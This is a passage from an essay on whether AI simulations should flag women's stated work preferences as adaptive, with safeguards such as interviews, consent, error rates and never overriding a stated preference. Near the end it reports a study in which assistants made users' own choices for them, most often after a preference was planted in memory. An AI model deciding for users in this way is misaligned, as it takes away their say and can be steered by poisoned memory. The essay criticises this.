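The argument is much weaker for Ines, who can speak for herself. A patient predictor is also meant to recover values the patient actually held, not ones she would have acquired in another life. Even an accurate prediction doesn't settle what to do, because a model can at best answer the counterfactual question of what a patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates that question from the normative claim that doctors should act on the answer.

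Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to represent particular people in a group discussion, using data from 2,290 people in Britain. In small groups, each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, and each person criticised the draft before the mediator revised it. Each digital representative read one person's opinion and wrote the criticism in that person's place. When fine-tuned representatives replaced everyone in a group, the estimated approval of the final statement fell little or not at all.

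That is a promising result for stated preferences, but another model estimated the approval, and Jarrett and colleagues call for checks by real people. The mediator also tended to ignore unusual criticisms. If Ines had an unusual objection, the group's statement might therefore be the same whether or not her representative expressed it. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the representatives for simulation and do not recommend using them as substitutes for human accountability.

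In *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can already use simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. They accept that models give answers that are too uniform and too agreeable, misrepresent some groups, reach humanlike answers by unhumanlike means and may fail in new situations, but they consider these problems solvable. They hope that better simulations will eventually help researchers explore counterfactuals and large policy changes.

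Anthis and colleagues also point out that a stereotype can be accurate. If about 90% of chief executives are men, a simulation with equal numbers of men and women is wrong. But an accurate figure for a group doesn't distinguish between its members, as the two stereotypes in the table show. Their defence of exploration doesn't apply to a preference filter either, because with each false positive the system wrongly discounts a woman's answer.

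### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to use a flag only as a reason to talk to the woman. If interviewers visit the 380 women flagged on individual evidence, they will meet 140 of the 200 who have adapted, whereas visiting 380 women at random would reach only about 76. A woman who is wrongly flagged then loses an hour but still has her say in the matter. Flagging women by stereotype would be no better than choosing them at random, since the women flagged this way are no more likely to have adapted than anyone else.

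Interviewers should also visit some women who weren't flagged, without knowing who was. If about 37 in 100 flagged women and 10 in 100 others are found to have adapted, the filter provides some information. If the shares are equal, the flags just reflect a stereotype. This checks the flags only against what women say when they have had time to think, because an interview can't reveal how a different childhood would have affected them.

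The conversation may itself change what Ines wants. *Constructive Alignment* notes that people often form preferences while answering, and that the wording of a question affects the result. An interviewer should not begin by saying that Ines would be happier with a job. It would be better to ask about her reasons and have her choose between a few pairs of invented jobs. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment on risky decisions, about half of the participants conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better through choices than through written instructions, and a quarter did better with instructions. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to help the actual person reflect on her preferences, instead of having a filter simulate that reflection.

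Ines should also have to agree before anyone simulates her, and be able to see and correct the result. *Behavior Latticing* recommends explicit consent and suggests letting people edit what the system proposes. But these safeguards give limited protection. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in Britain help build agents that represented their views on household energy. Most came to think that their agents represented them well, and some felt that the agents expressed their preferences better than they could. A separate survey found that the agents' answers matched people's only some of the time, and were more uniform and decisive than people's. Fell argues that taking part can create trust while hiding the errors. With 12 participants, the study can't show how common this is, but it suggests that people's approval of their simulated selves is weak evidence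 of accuracy.

A flag should include the probability that it is wrong. For the third simulator, the system should report "a 37% chance that this preference is adaptive", and it can do so only if someone has measured the error rates. Repeating the simulation 50 times would not justify more confidence. The system also shouldn't store the flag as a fact about Ines. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 choices that users should make for themselves. With neutral information in memory, the assistants made the choice for the user at most 3% of the time. They did so most often when the memory contained a planted preference, and users couldn't see why.

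The last safeguard is never to let a simulation alone override a stated preference. If there are enough training places, the system can invite all 1,000 women and accept their refusals, so it doesn't need a filter. If places are scarce, enrolling a flagged woman takes a place from someone who asked for one, and the flag is wrong 63% of the time.

The rule still allows other evidence, such as signs that Ines's husband is threatening her, or her own account of what she would like to be different. Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that respecting a person's will means respecting both her choices and her preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. Ines can help establish which of her preferences meet that description. She might say that she would reconsider if a nursery opened, or once her youngest child starts school. The system would then have a reason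 and a time to ask her again, without guessing what she would say in different circumstances.
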